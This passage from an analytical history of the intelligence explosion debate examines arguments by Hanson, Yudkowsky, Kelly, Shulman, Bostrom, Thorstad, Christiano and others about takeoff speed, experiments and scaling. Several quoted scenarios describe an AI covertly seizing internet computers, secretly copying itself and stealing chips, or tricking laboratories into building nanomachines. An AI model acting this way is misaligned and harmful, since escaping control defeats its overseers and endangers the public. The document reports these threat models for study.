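In the right-hand column, growth settles into an ordinary exponential instead of becoming infinite. After ten years computers would be about 16,000 times faster, compared with 32 times at the old rate. With a fixed delay, the pace of growth increases something like fourfold, which would still be an enormous change.

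Vinge's logarithm also prevents hardware from growing infinitely in a finite time, even if factories cause no delay. If each doubling of hardware adds one human-speed researcher's worth of output, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. These times shrink too slowly to have a finite total.

### The argument on the mailing list

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) objected almost immediately that computer power is not the same as smartness. He also said that Yudkowsky needed an argument for the claim that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

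Hanson returned to this two years later in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* (1998). He wrote that, as far as he knew, the pace of hardware improvement had not risen in proportion to the number of people working on it, and he asked whether anyone had figures. He also doubted that having many people work on computer research in 1700 would have achieved much.

The comparison of headcounts doesn't refute Yudkowsky's argument, because doubling the number of workers is different from doubling their speed. The example of 1700 is harder to answer, because even very fast computer designers at that time would have lacked electricity and precision machining, which people had to develop by building things and seeing what worked.

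Sullivan (1998), another member of the list, noted that engineers already used each generation of chips to lay out and simulate the next, so the loop was already running and had produced steady doubling. He saw no reason why the next step should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". Yudkowsky could have answered that slow human designers held the loop back, just as slow factories do in the table, and that it would speed up without them. Nobody in the exchange had the data to show which part of the loop was the slow one.

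Yudkowsky (1998) replied that critics had taken the series too seriously. He wrote that it illustrated positive feedback and was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever. He still regarded it as a minimum, since it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in the quality of thought. Hanson replied that the series might be far too optimistic in other ways, so Yudkowsky needed to defend calling it a minimum.

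Yudkowsky relied on Drexler for the physical side of the process, saying Drexler had assured him that "fast infrastructures" were possible. He therefore expected the singularity between one hour and one year after the first AI with superhuman scientific ability. This partly explained why factories were missing from the 1996 series, since molecular machines would replace them, but the difficulty then lay in making the first molecular machines.

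### Kelly against "thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, attacked this step in *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog, The Technium. He quoted a page from the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had helped to found. In the page's scenario, a new superhuman AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and, a few hours later, works out how to design proteins that fold as intended. It emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories, and two days later a courier delivers proteins that assemble themselves into the first nanomachine when mixed.

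Kelly gave the name "thinkism" to the belief that anyone who thinks cleverly enough about a problem can solve it. He argued that scientists don't yet have the data they would need to explain ageing or build a working fusion reactor, and that they can get it only from experiments, not from rereading the existing literature. In his view, many of these experiments take a fixed time because cells live at their own pace, and physicists a thousand times smarter would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A computer can simulate a cell at high speed, but someone has to check the simulation against real cells, which don't speed up.

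This is a good argument against discoveries within a day or a week, but it is much less informative about how fast science could go. Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI might well exist by 2045 and would speed up science, and he hoped the speedup would be significant. He gave no estimate of how many slow experiments a cure or a reactor requires, or how many could run at the same time. If laboratories could run a thousand at once, and an AI chose them well, research might go many times faster even if no single experiment finished sooner.

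Protein folding, the problem in the passage he quoted, has since supplied evidence for both sides. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold program used calculation alone to predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. But DeepMind had trained it on the roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century.

### Yudkowsky on how little data a mind needs

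Yudkowsky had argued the other side four months earlier, in May 2008, in *That Alien Message*, a short story with an argument in the middle. Neither piece was written as a reply to the other.

In the story, people are much cleverer than today, and potential Einsteins are a thousand times more common. One night the stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second. After about six weeks they have sent some four million bits, which form a picture, and then they stop for ten years. Cryptographers and physicists use the time to work out that the picture shows objects in a universe with five dimensions. The second picture shows how the objects move, and the third shows how their motion changes. The fourth adds little, and the fifth looks almost exactly as the physicists expected.

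Yudkowsky's moral is that scientists, including Einstein, extract only a tiny part of the information in their data. He accepts that one bit can, on average, rule out no more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, but 20 well-chosen bits can still pick out one hypothesis from a million. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its serious hypotheses by the third frame.

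A mind that has a hypothesis still has to find out whether it is true. Near the ground, the predictions of Einstein's theory and Newton's differ by far less than a webcam can detect, so more thought about the same frames could not decide between them. Astronomers decided by measuring Mercury's orbit and the bending of starlight near the sun. The need for such measurements follows from Yudkowsky's own rule that a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with. The limit he describes also assumes a mind that can search every possible theory, which would take infinite computing power.

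The end of the story is closer to Kelly's view than the moral suggests. The senders are slow, rather dim aliens who are simulating the human universe, and people set out to escape from it. They read the aliens' physics papers and learn more from the aliens' experiments than the aliens had. Then they design proteins, send orders to alien laboratories and trick somebody into mixing the vials. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the people, so the people think roughly sixty billion times faster. Even at that speed, they need experiments that somebody else has done and have to wait for deliveries.

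Both men accept that some physical steps are unavoidable, but they disagree about how many. If a discovery takes twenty tests in a row, each lasting three months, it takes at least five years however fast the researchers think. A mind that learned five times as much from each test might need only four tests and could finish in a year. In Yudkowsky's story, one order of proteins is enough and the design works the first time, but these are assumptions he built into the story.

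### The speed-up from inside and outside

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, later separated these cases in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) by comparing what observers inside and outside a society would see. He imagined a whole society living inside a computer. If the computer speeds up, the inhabitants and their surroundings speed up together, so nobody inside notices any change. To people outside, the society seems to race ahead until they can no longer follow it. On this view, an explosion of speed need not be an explosion of intelligence, since the same events may just be happening faster.

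The researchers in Yudkowsky's series still experience each doubling as taking two years, and they never reach the infinity that outsiders expect after four years.

That holds only if everything the researchers need is also inside the computer. A simulated circuit or a test of a new learning program runs on chips, so faster chips speed up the run and the researchers' thinking by the same factor. Faster chips don't speed up a chip factory or a colony of mice. For researchers running a million times faster than people, the two-day courier delivery in Kelly's example would take about 5,500 years of their time.

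Kelly's examples all come from the second group, so his argument applies to AI research mainly where that research needs new hardware or facts about the physical world. But an experiment on a computer gets shorter only if the chips get faster. If better software makes a researcher think 50 times faster on the same chips, a week-long test feels to that researcher like almost a year.

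## Copies, economies and returns on intelligence, 2008–2014

Ten years after their argument on the Extropians list, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky resumed it on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, most of them from late 2008, with guest contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself very quickly. Yudkowsky thought one system could do this largely in private. Hanson expected any rapid growth to come from a whole economy of people and machines that traded and copied each other's improvements.

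### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for millions of dollars. It plans to use its tools to build better tools, keep the improvements to itself, and emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was that of Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who in 1962 proposed computer tools that would help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The tools don't seem to have made the team dramatically more productive, even at improving tools, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community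 of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that human inventions had not changed the brain that produced them. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve the inventor itself, so he thought earlier history was a poor guide to such an AI. Hanson called this a new and untested theory, and said Yudkowsky had given no argument for ranking changes to the inventor so far above other innovations.

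Lenat's Eurisko is a closer test than Engelbart's team because it did rewrite its own rules, and it gained little from this. But it was a very weak program. Yudkowsky accepted that a weak AI would make no progress by rewriting itself, and compared it to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

The two men also disagreed about whether AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky argued that if two AIs with different designs both saw an apple, they would store the knowledge in different forms, and neither could easily use the other's. Hanson replied that new technologies usually start with many incompatible designs and then settle on shared standards, after which groups that share improvements overtake loners.

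Hanson also thought AI would need a huge stock of human knowledge. He called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. Large language models have since come a long way by roughly that method, so he was wrong about how AI would get human knowledge. But he was right that AI would need it, since the models' raw data is mostly human writing.

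### Copied minds as a workforce

Hanson said the AI scenario he understood best was whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a human brain in enough detail to run it as a program. An emulation would have the skills of the person they scanned, and its owner could copy it. In *Economics of the singularity*, Hanson (2008) imagined billions of machine workers packed into skyscrapers.

He had already calculated what such workers might do to economic growth. The model that Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, set out in the 1990s gives these growth rates:

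Before machine workers: (a + αn + γp) / (1 − β − γ)

After machine workers: (a + (α + γ)p) / (1 − β − α − γ)

- a is the rate at which general technology improves, 1% a year.
- n is the growth rate of the human population, 1.5% a year.
- p is the rate at which computers get cheaper, about 35% a year, which halves their price every two years.
- α, β and γ are the weights of labour, ordinary capital and computers in production: 0.25, 0.5 and 0.02.

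The first formula gives growth of 4.3% a year, so the economy doubles every 16 years. The second gives 45% a year, so it doubles every 18 months. Most of the increase comes from labour, which grows only as fast as the human population in the first formula but gets cheaper as fast as computers do in the second.

The machine workers do no research in this model. Technology improves and computers get cheaper at fixed rates however many workers there are, and anyone can produce a new worker instantly. Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with production experience. In that version, lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. The model is too sensitive to be useful for predicting dates, but it shows how much growth depends on the returns to experience.

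In the 2008 debate Hanson described how the first emulations might arrive. Once a project with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try to build one, and the winner would probably be no more than about a year ahead. It would then look for ways to run its emulation more cheaply, checking each time that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected the first cost reductions, of several orders of magnitude, to be easy and later ones to be much harder. Rivals would copy the leader, and the economy would settle into a new, faster rate of growth.

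Shulman replied that the emulations themselves would cut costs. A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of engineers. Once running an emulated engineer costs less than hiring a human one, the project can switch to millions of copies, limited by computing hardware rather than the supply of experts. An emulation can also study a subject at high speed and then be copied many times.

He described the process with three quantities:

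- s is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent so far on improving emulations.
- h is the amount of hardware the project has.
- e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run.

Knowledge then grows according to

ds/dt = h × e

Hardware stays fixed in the short run, and e rises as knowledge accumulates. This is an early model of a software intelligence explosion. The course of the explosion depends on how strongly e responds to s. Suppose doubling s multiplies e by 2^r, where r is what later researchers call the returns to research. If r is 1, knowledge doubles at a steady pace. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and if r is below 1, each takes longer.

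Shulman thought steady doubling would need a different relationship between e and s for every amount of hardware, but that is true only of doubling at one particular speed. Whatever r is, ten times as much hardware produces the same improvements in a tenth of the time, but it doesn't change whether they speed up or slow down.

The equation also has no term for experiments, although every shortcut in Hanson's scenario would need testing. An emulation might have to run for a long time before anyone knew whether it had stayed sane.

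Hanson objected instead that Shulman had confused having wealth with having an advantage at getting more. A company with cheap emulations has a profitable product, but rivals with money can invest in research too. Yudkowsky answered that the company gets its researchers wholesale while everyone else pays retail. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, presumably because the company can't rent out a copy that is doing its research. This is a good answer if the company sells its emulations. If it keeps them off the market, rivals have only human researchers, and Shulman expected governments to seize the technology and use it themselves.

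Shulman also expected copies of a few carefully chosen people to share the same aims and cooperate better than any human organisation. Hanson pointed out that twins fight, and doubted that copies would stay so loyal.

### One large mind or many small ones

In his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued, much as Solomonoff had, for one large mind over many small ones. He wrote that only a foolish boss would swap one programmer with ten years of experience for ten programmers with one year each.

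He was more interested in what a sudden gain in computing power would do for a single mind. In his example, an AI running on a thousand processors would need fifty years to finish the improvements it has planned, but it takes over poorly defended computers across the internet. Even if 10,000 times as much computing power made it only ten times faster, the fifty years would shrink to five, and every later improvement would apply to far more hardware.

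Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall or explode, because growth at a pace people could follow would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. In Shulman's equation, growth is perfectly steady only if r is exactly 1, but values close to 1 also leave people years to react if the process starts slowly enough. If r is 1.1 and the first doubling of knowledge takes a year, each doubling takes 93% as long as the one before. After ten years a doubling still takes about four months, and knowledge becomes infinite only after about fifteen years.

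### Hardware waiting for software

In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument that Solomonoff, Moravec and others had made in various forms. It holds that hardware as powerful as a human brain will soon be cheap, and that the software for human-level AI will probably follow within two decades. Shulman and Anders Sandberg considered what would happen if the software took much longer. Sandberg summarised their reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010):

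1. More hardware makes a finished AI program more effective, because its owners can run it faster, make it larger or run more copies.
2. Hardware keeps improving while researchers look for the software.
3. If researchers find the software early, the first human-level AI needs about the largest computer they can afford. They have no room for extra copies, so the explosion can at first go no faster than hardware improves.
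4. If they find it late, computers are already far more powerful than one human-level AI needs. They can run many copies, or much faster ones, straight away.
5. A late arrival is therefore more abrupt than an early one.

The spare computing power in the late case is a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines the term as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time the software is ready.

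To see how large an overhang could become, suppose that running one human-level AI requires a $1 billion computer in 2030 and that the price of computing halves every two years. Suppose also that the leading project always has $1 billion to spend on hardware and that the field has 1,000 human researchers.

| Software arrives in | Hardware for one copy | Copies on the first day | Growth in the research workforce |
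| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2030 | $1 billion | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2040 | $31 million | 32 | 3% |
| 2050 | About $1 million | 1,024 | Doubles |
| 2060 | About $30,000 | 32,768 | About 34 times as large |

If the software arrives in 2030, the project can still afford 1,024 copies by 2050, but people will have had twenty years to adjust. If it arrives in 2050, all 1,024 copies start work on the same day.

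Step 3 assumes that running the first AI takes the whole computer. This is no longer true of modern systems, because training a large language model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. A company that had just trained its first automated researcher would have enough computing power to run many copies immediately, even if it had found the software as soon as its hardware was good enough.

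Sandberg's explanation of why software might arrive late also raises a problem for the conclusion. Computing power had risen about a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suggested that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers must finish before they can move on. He thought 1,000 researchers with ten years would probably do at least as well as 10,000 with one.

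If some obstacle delays human-level AI until 2060, the 32,768 copies will face the same obstacle when they try to build something better. A later arrival means a larger workforce, but the explosion is sharp only if the steps that slowed human researchers don't also slow the copies.

Sandberg thought a late, sharp arrival would be especially dangerous because decades of disappointment would have left most societies unprepared. He mentioned slowing Moore's law as one possible precaution, though he doubted anyone would want to. Another was to develop brain emulation early, while hardware was still scarce.

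### Returns on thinking

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion from what he called the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation of AI is 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as capable as the people who started the process. If each percentage gain is instead nine-tenths of the one before, no generation ever becomes three times as capable as those people.

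As evidence, Chalmers pointed out that Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing important, though the difference in their design ability was relatively small. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers. Both objections are sound, and a thesis about what always happens needs more than one example.

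Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the question as one about return on investment. An AI spends thinking on better algorithms or more computing power, which let it do more thinking. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Its key number, k, was the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Yudkowsky described three cases for AI:

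- **k below 1, a "fizzle".** Each improvement takes exponentially more work, so millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one.
- **k slightly above 1, a "combustion".** AIs gradually take over more of the economy's thinking, and growth speeds up smoothly. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had predicted that the economy would double every month to every year.
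- **k well above 1, an "explosion".** An AI rewrites its software or gets hold of far more hardware, and reinvests the gains quickly because it doesn't have to wait for new chip factories.

Yudkowsky based his case for an intelligence explosion partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he inferred that better brains did not require exponentially more natural selection. He admitted that this short version of the argument was "incredibly oversimplified". Natural selection also tests every change on living animals, so the comparison is no evidence that an AI could improve itself without testing its changes.

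Fermi's reactor shows how a few slow steps can limit a whole process. It had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of them were delayed because they came from the later decay of fission products. Without these, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If all the neutrons had been immediate, the same k would have doubled them every tenth of a second. Research might be limited in the same way if it depends on an occasional slow experiment, even when nearly all the other work is fast.

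Yudkowsky did not intend the reactor as an argument by analogy. In his explosion scenario, the AI uses up the fast improvements it can make in software and existing hardware before it orders any proteins from outside laboratories, as in the scenario that Kelly had attacked. He also expected an AI, like a business but unlike a pile of uranium, to look for ways around an obstacle.

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky described people's inefficient use of experimental data as another kind of overhang. An AI that used existing data better could make more progress before it needed new experiments. He had explored the same theme in *That Alien Message*.

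### Bostrom's ratio

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expressed the speed of an explosion as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort applied to improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of this effort needed to gain one more unit of intelligence. People supply the effort at first. Once the system supplies most of it, each gain in intelligence also increases the effort behind the next gain.

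In Bostrom's example, a constant human effort doubles the system's capacity every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law and better software. Each doubling adds twice as many units as the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. Now suppose that I starts at 1 and that the system adds effort of its own, equal to the human effort at the start and rising in proportion to I. With time in months, the ratio becomes

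dI/dt = k(1 + I) × I, where k = (ln 2)/18

The 1 in the brackets is human effort, and the I is the system's. The final I comes from falling recalcitrance. When I reaches 10, the system supplies ten-elevenths of the effort. Intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, passes a thousand times its starting level just before 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures match those Thorstad reports for Bostrom's model.

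With the same starting point and the same effort, other assumptions about recalcitrance give very different results:

| Recalcitrance | Intelligence after 18 months | Intelligence after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls as 1/I | Infinite | Infinite |
| Stays constant | 3 | About 200 |
| Rises in proportion to I | 2.1 | 7 |

Bostrom gave several reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Engineers might find easy efficiency gains soon after the first brain emulation, an AI might absorb a whole library, and its owners might buy more hardware. Thorstad finds all of these plausible but sees no reason why they would keep intelligence growing fast for long. Bostrom also suggested that finding a single missing insight might be enough, but Thorstad thinks this only restates the hope that an explosion will happen.

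### Was design effort really constant?

Thorstad's most specific objection is that the 18-month example is historically wrong in two ways. The number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The gains also took increasing effort, and by 2014 a doubling required about eighteen times as much research effort as in 1971. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

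He is right that effort was not constant, but his conclusion doesn't follow for hardware. Bostrom defined recalcitrance as the effort per unit of gain, not per doubling. With a doubling every two years, the last doubling of the period added about three million times as many transistors as the first and took eighteen times the effort. Each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before. If chips had done the design work in proportion to their transistor count, and thinking had been the only input, each doubling would have taken a little over half as long as the previous one.

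His doubt about intelligence is harder to answer. He cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, which found that exponentially more computing power brought only linear improvement. That result depends partly on the scale used. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, and every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. But Bostrom's equation requires a scale for intelligence in general, and there is no agreed one.

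The best reply to Thorstad does not use such a scale. It concerns a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chip factories. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this kind of explosion. Davidson gives a simple definition in which software doubles when the same computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI. He uses r for the number of times software doubles when the total research input so far doubles. The same quantity decides the outcome in Shulman's equation.

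Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of improvement. But the workforce also grows with every round. If thinking is the only limit, progress keeps speeding up as long as each doubling of software takes less than twice the effort of the one before. Ideas can therefore get harder to find while progress speeds up, and only measurements of software research can show whether they get harder too fast for progress to keep accelerating.

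The reply still depends on the assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much research. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks applies here. If thinking takes up nine-tenths of the time in a process and waiting for experiments takes up the rest, speeding up only the thinking cannot make the process more than ten times faster.

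## Deep learning makes experiments expensive, 2015–2022

For most of AI's history, researchers could test their ideas on fairly ordinary computers. That changed with deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. Five years later, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 300,000 times as much computation, an amount that would have taken AlexNet's two cards about 4,500 years.

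According to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), the computing power used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or roughly tenfold a year. At the pace of Moore's law, it would have grown only sevenfold over that period. In an expanded version, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, OpenAI went back to 1959 and found that computing power had doubled about every two years until 2012. Part of the change came from faster chips, but most came from researchers using more chips at once and companies being willing to pay for them.

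OpenAI thought the largest runs used hardware that had cost a few million dollars. Since the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, OpenAI described the absolute limits as still far away. But if compute kept growing tenfold a year, the largest runs would go from needing $5 million of hardware to needing the whole trillion in a little over five years, unless chips became much cheaper. Growth was slower over the whole decade to 2022, with a doubling time closer to six months.

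The trend describes the results that used the most computing, but many important ideas needed very little. OpenAI listed several of them in an appendix, measuring their computing in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the computing done in a day by a machine that performs a quadrillion operations a second.

| Result | Year | Petaflop/s-days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variational autoencoder, a method for generating data | 2013 | Less than 0.0000055 |
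| AlexNet | 2012 | 0.0058 |
| Transformer, the design behind most later language models | 2017 | 0.089 |
| Neural architecture search | 2016 | 22 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | About 1,700 |

The first test of the Transformer used only about 15 times as much computing as AlexNet. Finding out what the design could do took much more. OpenAI's GPT-3, a Transformer from 2020, used about 40,000 times as much computing as that first test.

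Neural architecture search was a narrow kind of automated AI research. A program proposed a design for a neural network, trained the network, and used its score to make better proposals. One program trained 12,800 networks this way, using 800 graphics cards for 28 days. Almost all of that computing was used to run the experiments rather than to generate the designs.

### Small runs that predict large ones

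Researchers who can't afford many large experiments need to learn as much as possible from small ones. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that this was often possible. They trained many language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. Loss fell along a smooth curve as computing power rose:

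L = (k/C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and k is a constant. The curve held over about eight orders of magnitude, as long as the models had enough data and were the right size for the available computing power.

AI companies wanted such large training runs because the exponent is small. Doubling the computing lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and multiplying it by ten lowers the loss by 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

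But a smooth curve also lets researchers predict the result of a large run from small ones. To compare two designs, a lab can train small versions of each, draw both curves, and see which is likely to be better at full size. If each trial uses a thousandth of the computing of the final run, the lab can run 1,000 trials with the computing needed for one full-sized test. Kaplan and colleagues could also roughly predict the end of a run from its early part, so a lab can stop a poor run before it has used much computing. They also found that the ratio of a network's width to its depth could vary by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss, so experiments to tune that ratio were hardly worth doing.

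Small runs can mislead, though. Networks with only one layer did not fit the curve, so Kaplan and colleagues left them out. Identical models that started from different random numbers differed in loss by about 0.02. For the larger models in the study, 15–20% more computing would reduce loss by about the same amount, so a single trial could easily miss a useful but modest improvement.

The most expensive error concerned how to divide a growing computing budget between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a lab with ten times as much computing should make its model about five times larger and train it on only twice as much text. In 2022 DeepMind researchers, using a model called Chinchilla, found that both should grow roughly threefold. By then, companies had trained several very large models on too little text. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*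 (2024) traces much of the disagreement to the small scale of the earlier experiments and to the way they counted parameters. Researchers who thought faster might have spotted the mistake sooner, but they would still have needed to run the larger experiments to confirm it.

### Why more chips can't always shorten a run

Training proceeds in steps. In each step the chips process a batch of text in parallel and then adjust the model, and the next step can't start until they have finished. Larger batches need fewer steps but waste some computing. For a given model and target loss, Kaplan and colleagues used this relationship:

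(S/S₀ − 1)(E/E₀ − 1) = 1

Training a model requires a minimum number of steps and a minimum amount of text. A reasonable compromise is to use twice the minimum of both. From there, cutting the steps by 45% takes 5.5 times as much computing, and no number of chips can cut them by more than half.

This limits parallelization inside a single experiment. It was less of an obstacle to training larger models. Kaplan and colleagues found that a run with 1,000 times as much computing needed only about 23% more steps, so a company that could buy enough chips could train much larger models without waiting much longer.

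### Eighteen times as many researchers

A fast-growing input can be a sign that progress is getting harder. AI Impacts warned against taking OpenAI's trend as evidence that far more capable systems would arrive soon, and pointed to drug research, where spending had grown exponentially while progress stayed steady.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, looked for this pattern in the American economy as a whole, computer chips, crop yields, medicine and individual companies. They started from a simple equation:

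rate of progress = number of researchers × research productivity

If progress stays steady while the number of researchers grows, each researcher must be contributing less. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" found falling research productivity in every area it examined. Research effort on Moore's law had risen eighteenfold since the early 1970s, or about 7% a year. Thorstad used this eighteenfold rise against Bostrom.

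This undermines models that start from a fixed research community producing steady doublings, as Solomonoff's and Bostrom's do. If the difficulty of improving chips depends on how far they have already improved, a community that stayed at its 1971 size would have managed about ten doublings by 2014 instead of more than twenty. Chips would have become roughly a thousand times denser instead of three million times, and each further doubling would have taken nearly eight years.

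It does much less damage to the explosion itself. With this correction, Solomonoff's second equation becomes

d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x^0.2

where x is computing power per dollar and c is the size of the research community. In his main example, the community became infinite after 11 years. Now it does so after between 14 and 15. Researchers only later tried to measure the same effect in AI software.

Bloom and colleagues counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so a company that bought more test equipment would appear to have hired more people. Their figure therefore can't show how much of the extra effort was thinking and how much was experiments. If equipment accounted for most of the increase, automated thinkers would help less than the corrected equation suggests.

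### Christiano expects weaker AI to help first

Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI would transform the world before anyone built an extremely powerful system. *Arguments about fast takeoff*, his short summary of the essay, defined a slow takeoff as one in which the economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff, by this definition, requires the economy to grow by about 19% a year for four years.

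He reasoned that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually almost as useful. Companies would therefore have an AI that was mediocre at improving AI before they had one that was great at it, and they would use the mediocre one. It would speed up research a little, leading to a better AI that would speed up research a little more. By the time an excellent automated researcher arrived, earlier systems would probably have made many of the easy improvements.

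In this argument, computing power is mainly a question of money. Christiano thought that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that could merely transform it. This assumes that half the money buys a large part of the ability. The scaling laws gave him some support, since halving the computing power raises the loss by only about 3.5%. But a small change in loss might bring a large change in what a model can do. Yudkowsky later pointed out that many abilities had seemed to "click" at the same time between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

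Experiments play a smaller part in the argument. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano said that when AI took over from people, it would at first improve itself on the same timescale as people had been improving it. That timescale would already include any time human researchers had spent waiting for experiments.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) also published Yudkowsky's comments on the original essay. Yudkowsky thought a nearly finished technology often has almost no impact. His example was chimpanzees, which share most of the human brain's design but haven't gone a tenth of the way to the moon. Christiano had already answered this argument by saying that evolution never tried to make chimpanzees useful, whereas companies will try to make every early AI useful. I find no fault in that answer, but it shows only that companies will look for useful early versions, and some technologies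 don't have any.

Yudkowsky also returned to the comparison with nuclear reactors, where a multiplication factor of 1.001 gives a completely different result from 0.999. That is true in the long run, but how soon the difference appears depends on how long each round takes. If each round of AI research took three months and brought gains 0.1% larger than the last, the gains would take more than 170 years to double. A sudden takeoff requires the factor to rise well above 1, or the rounds to be very short.

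His own example of a fast takeoff had changed since 2008, and the AI now needed a great many chips and had to test its ideas. In the example, a company uses an AI to improve itself, gets excited by the result, and gives it ten times as much computing. The AI then secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere, which steals graphics chips and "tries experiments" until it becomes superintelligent.

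Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50% in a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, though mostly for cases close to the dividing line. If AI output adds to human output, that line is at about a tripling of AI output each year. The economy would first double in a single year when AI went from matching human output to producing three times as much. It would have just doubled over the previous four years, as AI grew from about 1% of human output to 100%. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares to skiing down Mount Everest, also describes continuous but very fast change.

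### Drexler's research services

In 1986, Eric Drexler imagined an artificial engineer the size of a coffee mug. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) replaced it with a large collection of specialised services. In slides for *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he described research and development as "a bunch of tasks to automate". One service might prepare data, another propose network designs, and others train and test them. Engineers would use the results to build better services, including ones for research. AI would therefore speed up its own development without any single system that improved itself or had its own goals. A company could still build such an agent, but as one product among many.

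Drexler's list of tasks includes running experiments, but a service that runs them still needs chips, as neural architecture search did. The framework describes how research might be organised, and would apply equally to a lab with unlimited chips and to one where services had to wait for them.

Drexler was optimistic about hardware for running AI, arguing that a computer performing a quadrillion operations a second probably exceeded the basic capacity of a human brain. If so, there would be plenty of hardware for services that had finished training, but we can't infer from this how much a lab would need to develop and test new ones.

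As Drexler expected, AI companies have automated research one task at a time, with people still choosing the priorities. But a single general-purpose language model now does many of the tasks he assigned to separate services, and a company can make copies of it.

### Karnofsky's copies

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made copying central again in a series of essays in 2021. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* introduced PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement"), which meant any AI system, or group of systems, that could do essentially everything people do to advance science and technology.

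He argued that for much of history, more people had more ideas, and those ideas helped feed still more people. This loop weakened once richer societies stopped having larger families. PASTA would restore it, because its owners could turn new wealth into more researchers by buying computers. The workforce facing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which Bloom and colleagues had measured, could then grow much faster than the human population.

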